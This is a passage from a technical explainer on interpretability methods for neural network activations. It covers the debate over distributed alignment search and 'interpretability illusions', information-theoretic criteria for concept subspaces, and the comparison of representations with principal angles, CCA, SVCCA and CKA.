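| Diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Other diagonal (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The projection onto the first diagonal is −0.71 for the base and +0.71 for the source. Replacing the base's projection with the source's adds 1 to both coordinates and changes the output from 0 to 1. The diagonal also carries the full bit about the feature, so it passes tests of both information and causal effect. Yet the output is always 0 on real inputs. The diagonal combines a *disconnected* direction, which varies but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* direction, which never varies on real inputs but would affect the output if it did.

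Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that appeared only once. They used DAS to find a direction for name order in the space of one MLP's 3,072 neurons. A matrix maps these neurons to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space are disconnected. For comparison, they learned a direction in the residual stream just after that MLP. In this case, they counted the part read by three attention heads known to copy the name as connected.

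| Part patched | Reduction in the preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A reduction of 100% leaves the two names with equal scores on average.)

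The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did not help. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. The researchers tested both directions on new names and sentence templates, so simple overfitting does not explain the difference. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers pass on at that position, and checking the result in other ways.

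### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part.

Their main example is a network that stores a number x as (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. Both sides agree that the third coordinate carries the signal. But when Wu and colleagues kept only its connected part, the effect of patching fell to 20%, so the test seemed to reject the third coordinate's direction.

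The 20% comes from putting a vector of length 0.45 into a formula that requires length 1. With the correct length, the connected part has the full effect, and the third coordinate passes the test. However, the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) also passes, and Makelov and colleagues consider it illusory in this network. The output depends on only one direction, so every direction with an effect has the same connected part. The example therefore still shows that the test cannot always separate the two cases.

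Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. To them, changing 4.2% of answers in a model that does the task correctly over 90% of the time looked like a failure to find anything. They also pointed out that the preference measure can mislead. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and patching lowers this to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 47% shift is large for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also said that a further experiment, on factual recall, invited overfitting because Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts.

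The disagreement is partly about what counts as a unit. One could describe the MLP as containing two subspaces whose effects cancel, like the two diagonals in the example. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it unlikely, because the same search succeeds with random weights. There is little dispute about the measurements, since Wu and colleagues also got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

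They also found that a direction confined to any single attention head in that layer changed no answers, while a direction spanning all the heads changed many. The heads may hold the information jointly, or each head's effect may be too small to change an answer alone, which a count of changed answers would not reveal.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) later sought a more general account of such results. They proved that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonals have effects of +1 and −1, which sum to the whole's effect of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

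DAS favours such parts because its usual loss keeps rewarding a larger effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the median DAS score was two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction learned for film-review sentiment had three times the effect of patching the whole activation, which at that point is equivalent to replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of maximising the effect, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models.

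Patching a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation even when the network uses that direction. For the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine, the effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. The excess comes largely from the training objective, so it is not evidence that DAS has isolated the variable more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found sites inside the network where DAS had a clear effect but patching the whole activation had none, which is closer to the original illusion.

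Patching can also create activations that never occur naturally, such as (0, 1) in the example. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens. If real activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found that DAS, SAE reconstructions and patches along the difference between two means all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

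This is harmless if the change doesn't affect the later layers, but not if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues modified DAS to penalize unnatural activations, which reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. Nearly independent parts, such as the blocks that Huang and Hahn learned, can be recombined more freely than the two diagonals in the example, which share a full bit of information.

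### Criteria for a complete concept subspace

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, define in information terms what it means for a subspace to hold all of a concept and nothing else. Let C be the concept's value, such as singular or plural, and X the next word. Split the activation H into its part in the subspace, H∥, and the remainder, H⊥. An ideal subspace meets four criteria:

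| Criterion | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | I(C; H⊥) = 0 | The remainder has no information about the concept |
| Encapsulation | I(C; H∥) = I(C; H) | The subspace has all of it |
| Containment | I(X; H∥ \| C) = 0 | The subspace says nothing else about the next word |
| Stability | I(X; H⊥ \| C) = I(X; H \| C) | The remainder keeps everything else |

Correlations in ordinary text would make even the right subspace fail the erasure criterion. Suppose a model produces only two words, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. One direction stores which verb it is, and another stores whether it is singular. The verb determines the number, so after the number direction is removed, the rest of the activation still carries all 0.88 bits about number. A researcher could meet the criterion only by deleting the information about the verb as well.

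Guerner and colleagues therefore pair each H∥ with an H⊥ drawn independently from another context, and have the model predict a word from the combination. In the example, "go" and "walk" would then each be singular 70% of the time, so the choice of verb would carry no information about number. Because the words come from the model's predictions, the calculation measures the subspace's effect on the output without a probe. Like patching, though, it relies on activations that may never occur naturally.

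The experiments used LEACE to find one-dimensional subspaces for verb number in English, gender in French, and opinions in restaurant reviews. The scores below are fractions of the ideal value.

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
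| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Average, including reviews | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

In GPT-2 large, a single direction carried about half the information about verb number, and the rest of the activation carried 22%. Some of the missing quarter may be information that the two parts carry only jointly, as in the XOR example.

The researchers then replaced the part of the activation in the subspace with values from contexts of a chosen grammatical number, and checked whether the model preferred the matching verb form. It did so almost as often as it had originally chosen the correct form. A subspace can therefore control a concept without containing all the information about it. The same intervention failed for French gender, which Guerner and colleagues attribute to the weaker French model. They could not search for the subspace that best meets their criteria,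 because evaluating the criteria exactly takes too much computation.

### Perturbing activations along a direction

Sensitivity tests need neither labels nor paired inputs. The researcher replaces an activation a with a + αd, where d is a unit vector and α is the distance moved, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change, usually by KL divergence. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) applies this test to about 2 million tokens, with distances from 0 to 101. For comparison, two real activations at the perturbed layer are on average 82 apart.

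This test, combined with variance, can reveal high-variance directions that the network does not use. In the true/false classifier, moving activations several standard deviations along the length or spare-copy direction has no effect, but moving them two standard deviations along the low-variance working-copy direction changes the answer.

The distance should reflect how much each direction naturally varies. A fixed distance would make the dormant coordinate in the patching example look important, although it is always 0. Several distances are worth trying, because *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes plateaus around real activations where small changes have little effect. A direction may therefore look unimportant at a short distance but matter at a longer one. In the same study, GPT-2 was more sensitive to movement towards other real activations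 than to movement in random directions, so random directions are a weak baseline.

A direction with low average sensitivity may still matter for a rare task. An effect on the output also does not show what the direction represents, so the test complements measuring MI with a label but cannot replace it.

### How often informative subspaces prove causal

How often a network uses the properties that can be read from its activations depends on the property, the model and the test. In the BERT experiments, four of six readable properties clearly mattered more than random directions when the word was visible, though the comparison was barely meaningful for grammatical relations.

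Tiwari and colleagues found that removing features a truth probe shared with the model changed more answers than removing features that ranked high only for the probe. The gap was much smaller when they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The probe-only features therefore affected answers far more than random features did, but removing them left most answers unchanged. The changes also went mostly in one direction. In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true.

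*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text. Probes on the full activation were almost perfect in both. Changing a single direction at a key layer had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B, but changing one direction or a larger subspace in BAGEL had no selective effect. Probe accuracy also couldn't be used to find the right layer in Chameleon-7B, because it was perfect at every layer.

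Some negative results may be wrong, since testing one part at a time can miss parts that work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single-site patching misses in a simplified setting, where the output is a cubic function of the values at several sites. With two sites, x and y, the function has ten coefficients. Three belong to terms that involve both sites (xy, x²y and xy²), and changing one site at a time cannot determine these. The undetermined share is 30% with two sites and 71% with five.

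## Comparing subspaces across inputs, layers and models

A researcher may want to know whether a model uses the same part of its activations for two texts, or whether two models represent the same things. Two subspaces can match by containing the same directions or by carrying the same information along different directions.

The angle between two subspaces does not determine how much information they share. Suppose one layer stores the answer to a yes/no question in its first coordinate, a later layer stores it in its second, and both answers are equally likely. The two directions are at right angles, but each value determines the other, so their mutual information (MI) is 1 bit. If the later layer instead uses its first coordinate for an unrelated question, the directions are identical and the MI is zero.

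The directions of two subspaces can be compared only if both subspaces lie in the same space, where each coordinate refers to the same axis. To compare the information they carry, we need to measure both on the same inputs, so that each value from one can be paired with a value from the other.

| What is compared | Directions | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts at one layer of a model | Yes | Only if their tokens can be paired |
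| Two layers of the residual stream, same texts | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons of two different MLP blocks, same texts | No | Yes |
| Two separately trained models, same texts | No | Yes |

### Principal angles and overlap

The first *principal angle* between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later principal angle is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to all those already chosen. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles.

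For two subspaces of k dimensions, the angles combine into a single overlap score between 0 and 1:

overlap = tr(PQ) / k = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ

Here P = UUᵀ and Q = VVᵀ are the two projections, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The floor and a wall of a room, treated as planes, have principal angles of 0° and 90°, so their overlap (the mean squared cosine of these angles) is 0.5. This is lower than the 2/3 expected by chance for two planes in three dimensions. In general, two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d, because a random direction has, on average, k/d of its squared length inside any given k-dimensional subspace.

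In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the chance level of overlap is 0.2% for subspaces of ten dimensions but 49% for subspaces of 2,000. The score measures how much of the squared length of each direction in one subspace lies inside the other, on average, rather than how many directions they share. Two random subspaces of 2,000 dimensions would almost certainly share none, because 2,000 + 2,000 is less than 4,096.

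### The subspaces of different texts

The chance level matters for a study on the forum LessWrong by tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*. It measured how many directions Llama-3-8B needs for a text, as follows:

1. Run the model on the text and stack the vectors from every layer and token into one matrix.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the vectors' squared length they hold.
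3. Restrict what each layer adds to the residual stream to the top n directions.
4. Find the n at which the model again gives the text as high a probability as it did without the restriction.

A short passage about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions. The passage's length may partly explain this number, because about 70 tokens across the model's 32 layers gave a matrix with only about 2,240 rows, which could not have yielded more directions than that.

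The study then compared this subspace with those of three other texts: a statement about relativity, a message of congratulations and a list of translations. For every pair, tr(PQ) was within about 1% of the value expected by chance, which is the product of the two subspaces' sizes divided by 4,096. From this, tailcalled concluded that each text's subspace looked random, and called this a null result. The explanations tailcalled proposed were superposition, combining layers that may use directions differently, and general-purpose reasoning methods that apply to all texts.

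Comparing the overlap with chance was right, because an overlap of about half would otherwise look like strong evidence of sharing. But the subspaces are not fully random. For two random 1,886-dimensional subspaces, tr(PQ) would be about 868 and would typically vary by less than 1. A 1% discrepancy from that value would be about 9, which is small but far more than chance would produce.

A larger sample shows the structure more clearly. The author had the model generate 1,291 texts and found the subspace for each. For each direction, the author then added up how much of it lay inside each subspace. The sums ranged from about 625 to nearly the maximum of 1,291, whereas random subspaces would have produced sums within a range no more than about 72 wide. Some directions were therefore part of almost every text's subspace, while others were shared much less.

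The minimum of 625 is weak evidence for the author's conclusion that no direction is reserved for a particular subject, because a subspace that fills half the space will include part of almost any direction, whether or not the text needs it. In another test, the model restricted to the first passage's subspace wrote about being happy even without a prompt, whereas the unrestricted model mostly wrote mathematics questions, so the subspace did contain something specific to that passage. Comparing the ten most important directions for each text would be more sensitive, because even an overlap of 10% would be about 40 times the chance level.

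### Canonical correlations

A researcher can compare two models that have no shared directions by running both on the same inputs and looking for information they have in common. The standard method is *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. It finds one direction in each space so that the values projected onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller space has dimensions. The pairs' correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, are the *canonical correlations*.

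*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a neuron as a vector with one entry per input, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. Two layers evaluated on the same inputs therefore give subspaces of the same space. Once each neuron's mean has been subtracted, the canonical correlations that CCA computes are the cosines of the principal angles between these subspaces.

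As mentioned earlier, the canonical correlations determine the MI of jointly Gaussian variables:

I(X; Y) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

*Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) outlines a proof. Invertible linear maps do not change MI, so one can switch to the canonical directions, where each value correlates only with its partner. The total MI is then the sum of the MI of each pair. If both values in a pair have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, their covariance matrix has determinant 1 − ρ². Their joint entropy is therefore lower than the sum of their separate entropies by −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is the pair's MI.

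| Canonical correlation | MI |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits |

One pair with a correlation of 0.9 therefore carries almost as much information as six pairs with a correlation of 0.5 each, so the average correlation is a poor measure of the total information in bits.

The formula's errors can be large when the data are not Gaussian. Suppose two models each store the same yes/no answer as +1 or −1, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The stored values have a correlation of 0.99, so the formula gives 2.83 bits, but the answer has only 1 bit. If one model instead stores a number x, distributed symmetrically around zero, and the other stores x², the correlation is zero and the formula gives 0 bits, even though x determines x². *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a paper on interstellar gas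 clouds, describes a case where the correlation is zero but the true MI grows without limit.

Two representations can have positive MI without containing a common component, even when the MI is exact. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) contrasts MI with a stricter measure from Gács and Körner, which counts only what one can compute from either variable alone. In the earlier example, the unreliable friend's report carries 0.53 bits about the coin toss, but the stricter measure is zero because no non-trivial fact can be worked out with certainty both from the report alone and from the toss alone.

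### What SVCCA and CKA change

CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as one with most of the variance. *SVCCA*, Raghu and colleagues' method, reduces this problem by first keeping only the highest-variance directions of each layer, usually enough to account for 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA and averages the correlations.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapted for comparing networks, goes further. If X and Y hold the two sets of centred activations, with one row per input, then

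CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. This is equivalent to calculating the dot product between every pair of inputs in each model and comparing the two resulting tables. It also amounts to comparing the PCA directions of the two models, with each pair weighted by the product of their variances. Any invertible linear map leaves CCA unchanged, whereas CKA is unaffected only by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

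To see the difference, suppose two models each have the dimensions A (with a standard deviation of 10) and B (which stores a yes/no answer) from the earlier example. In the first case, B stores the same answer in both models, but their A values are unrelated. In the second case, the A values are identical, but B stores the answer to an unrelated question in each model.

| What the models share | Mean CCA | SVCCA | CKA |
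|---|---|---|---|
| The answer in B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| The values in A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.9999 |

Mean CCA cannot distinguish the two cases. SVCCA discards B because A alone accounts for just over 99% of the variance, and CKA gives B almost no weight. A CKA score, whether low or high, is therefore not evidence about whether two models share a representation of a particular property. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the dependence measure on which CKA is based is not an estimate of MI, and neither is CKA.

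The main evidence for CKA comes from a test on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from different random starting weights. For each layer, the test checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA correctly matched layers 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for SVCCA and 10.6% for CCA. On transformers, all the methods had some success and the differences were much smaller. The test shows that CKA is good at matching layers by depth in some networks, but it doesn't show that CKA measures the information those layers share.

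SVCCA has some support from an intervention. Raghu and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier and kept only the directions on which the copies agreed most. Keeping 25 of these directions in a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all its dimensions. Raghu and colleagues describe many low-variance directions as primarily noise, but Salfati's results for GPT-2 suggest that this assumption is unsafe for language models.

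### Correlations from small samples

With too few inputs, CCA finds strong correlations even between unrelated data. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, explain that if there are fewer samples than the dimensions of the two datasets combined, some correlations are always exactly 1. With 1,000 inputs and two layers of 768 dimensions, at least 536 of the 768 correlations equal 1, so the Gaussian formula gives infinite MI. If each layer has at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, both span the whole space of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps then gives all such layers the same score.

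The problem shrinks only slowly with more data. With 10,000 samples from two unrelated 768-dimensional Gaussian layers, the largest canonical correlation would still be about 0.53, and the formula would give about 46 bits of MI.

Applying PCA first helps, but it requires choosing how many directions to keep. Song and colleagues simulated 30 samples of two 20-dimensional datasets. The datasets shared three signals, and each also had two stronger signals unrelated to the other dataset. Keeping five directions worked best. Keeping more made the correlations too high, and keeping fewer discarded some of the weaker shared signals.

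The estimated directions can be wrong as well as the correlations. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023) proved in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* that the estimated directions do not converge to the true ones if the dimensions grow in proportion to the number of samples. *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (2025) cites neuroscience research in which correlations found in the original data did not hold in new data. Researchers should therefore measure the correlations on fresh inputs, as they should for directions chosen using labels, especially before patching along the directions.

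### Are large models becoming more alike?

CKA has a similar bias. For two unrelated Gaussian representations with d dimensions and n inputs, its expected value is about d/(n + d), or 0.8 with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs. This value is lower for real activations that use fewer directions, but wider models still tend to look more alike.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that this bias had affected the well-known claim that models' representations converge as the models improve, even between image models and text models. They also identified a second bias. Studies often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their highest score is larger by chance.

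Their correction works with any similarity measure. They shuffle the inputs of one model many times, recalculate the score s each time, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the shuffled scores must be maxima too.

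The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Linear CKA correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. A measure of whether the two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other, but not about the distances between them. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, so the results weaken the case for global convergence but don't rule it out.

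Other recent work supports using more than one measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that a rise in one score does not mean two representations are converging in every respect. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that, in brain recordings, CKA agreed closely with a measure based on pairwise comparisons of inputs (correlation 0.91). But CKA gave higher scores in one visual region and lower ones in early visual areas, because it favours a few dominant components.

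Differences in data quality can also look like differences between models. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes much of the alignment between networks to the amount of training data and how noisy it is. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) uses repeated observations to correct linear CKA for noise in the inputs used for the comparison.

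### Comparing positions and layers with discrete codes

CCA misses nonlinear relationships, and general MI estimators work poorly with thousands of dimensions. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by compressing the activations first. They trained a network to replace a whole block of activations, such as those of all prompt tokens across most layers, with a single code from a set of 64 to 1,024. The network could roughly reconstruct the block from its code. They then calculated the MI between the codes of two blocks by counting how often each pair of codes occurred together. The two blocks can come from different positions and layers and can differ in size.

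To find out how far ahead small language models plan, researchers measured the MI between the prompt's code and the code for the last-layer activation that determines each later token. For sentences from an artificial grammar, this MI was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. It did not fall in this way for a task that required finding a path through a network of numbered points. On short paths, the prompt's code carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

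Each path problem had two correct answers and at least one decoy path that never reached the goal. When the model gave one correct answer, the prompt's code still carried more information about the other correct path than about a decoy: 6 to 8 times as much for short paths and 1.4 to 1.9 times as much for long ones. Training models to predict several tokens at once instead of one made no consistent difference.

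In a model trained on web text, the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens carried the most information about the next prediction. The final token alone carried most of the information those 16 tokens provided.

The codes are very coarse. On the short path task, the network reduced each prompt's roughly 590,000 activation values to one of 256 codes, or at most 8 bits. The reconstruction error was 75% of the length of the original activations. A low MI may therefore mean only that the code discarded the relevant details. In tests on pairs of activations with known MI, the codes ranked the pairs correctly, which supports the paper's comparisons but not its absolute MI values. The paper includes no activation patching, so its results show what the prompt's activations predict, but not whether the model uses that information to plan.

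Counting codes also makes MI estimates too high, as with any plug-in estimate of MI. The paper's appendix gives this bias the wrong sign, so its proposed correction would roughly double the error, but the main results use the uncorrected estimates. A similar bias in both MI values would pull their ratio towards 1, so it cannot explain the ratios above 1 in the comparison of paths.
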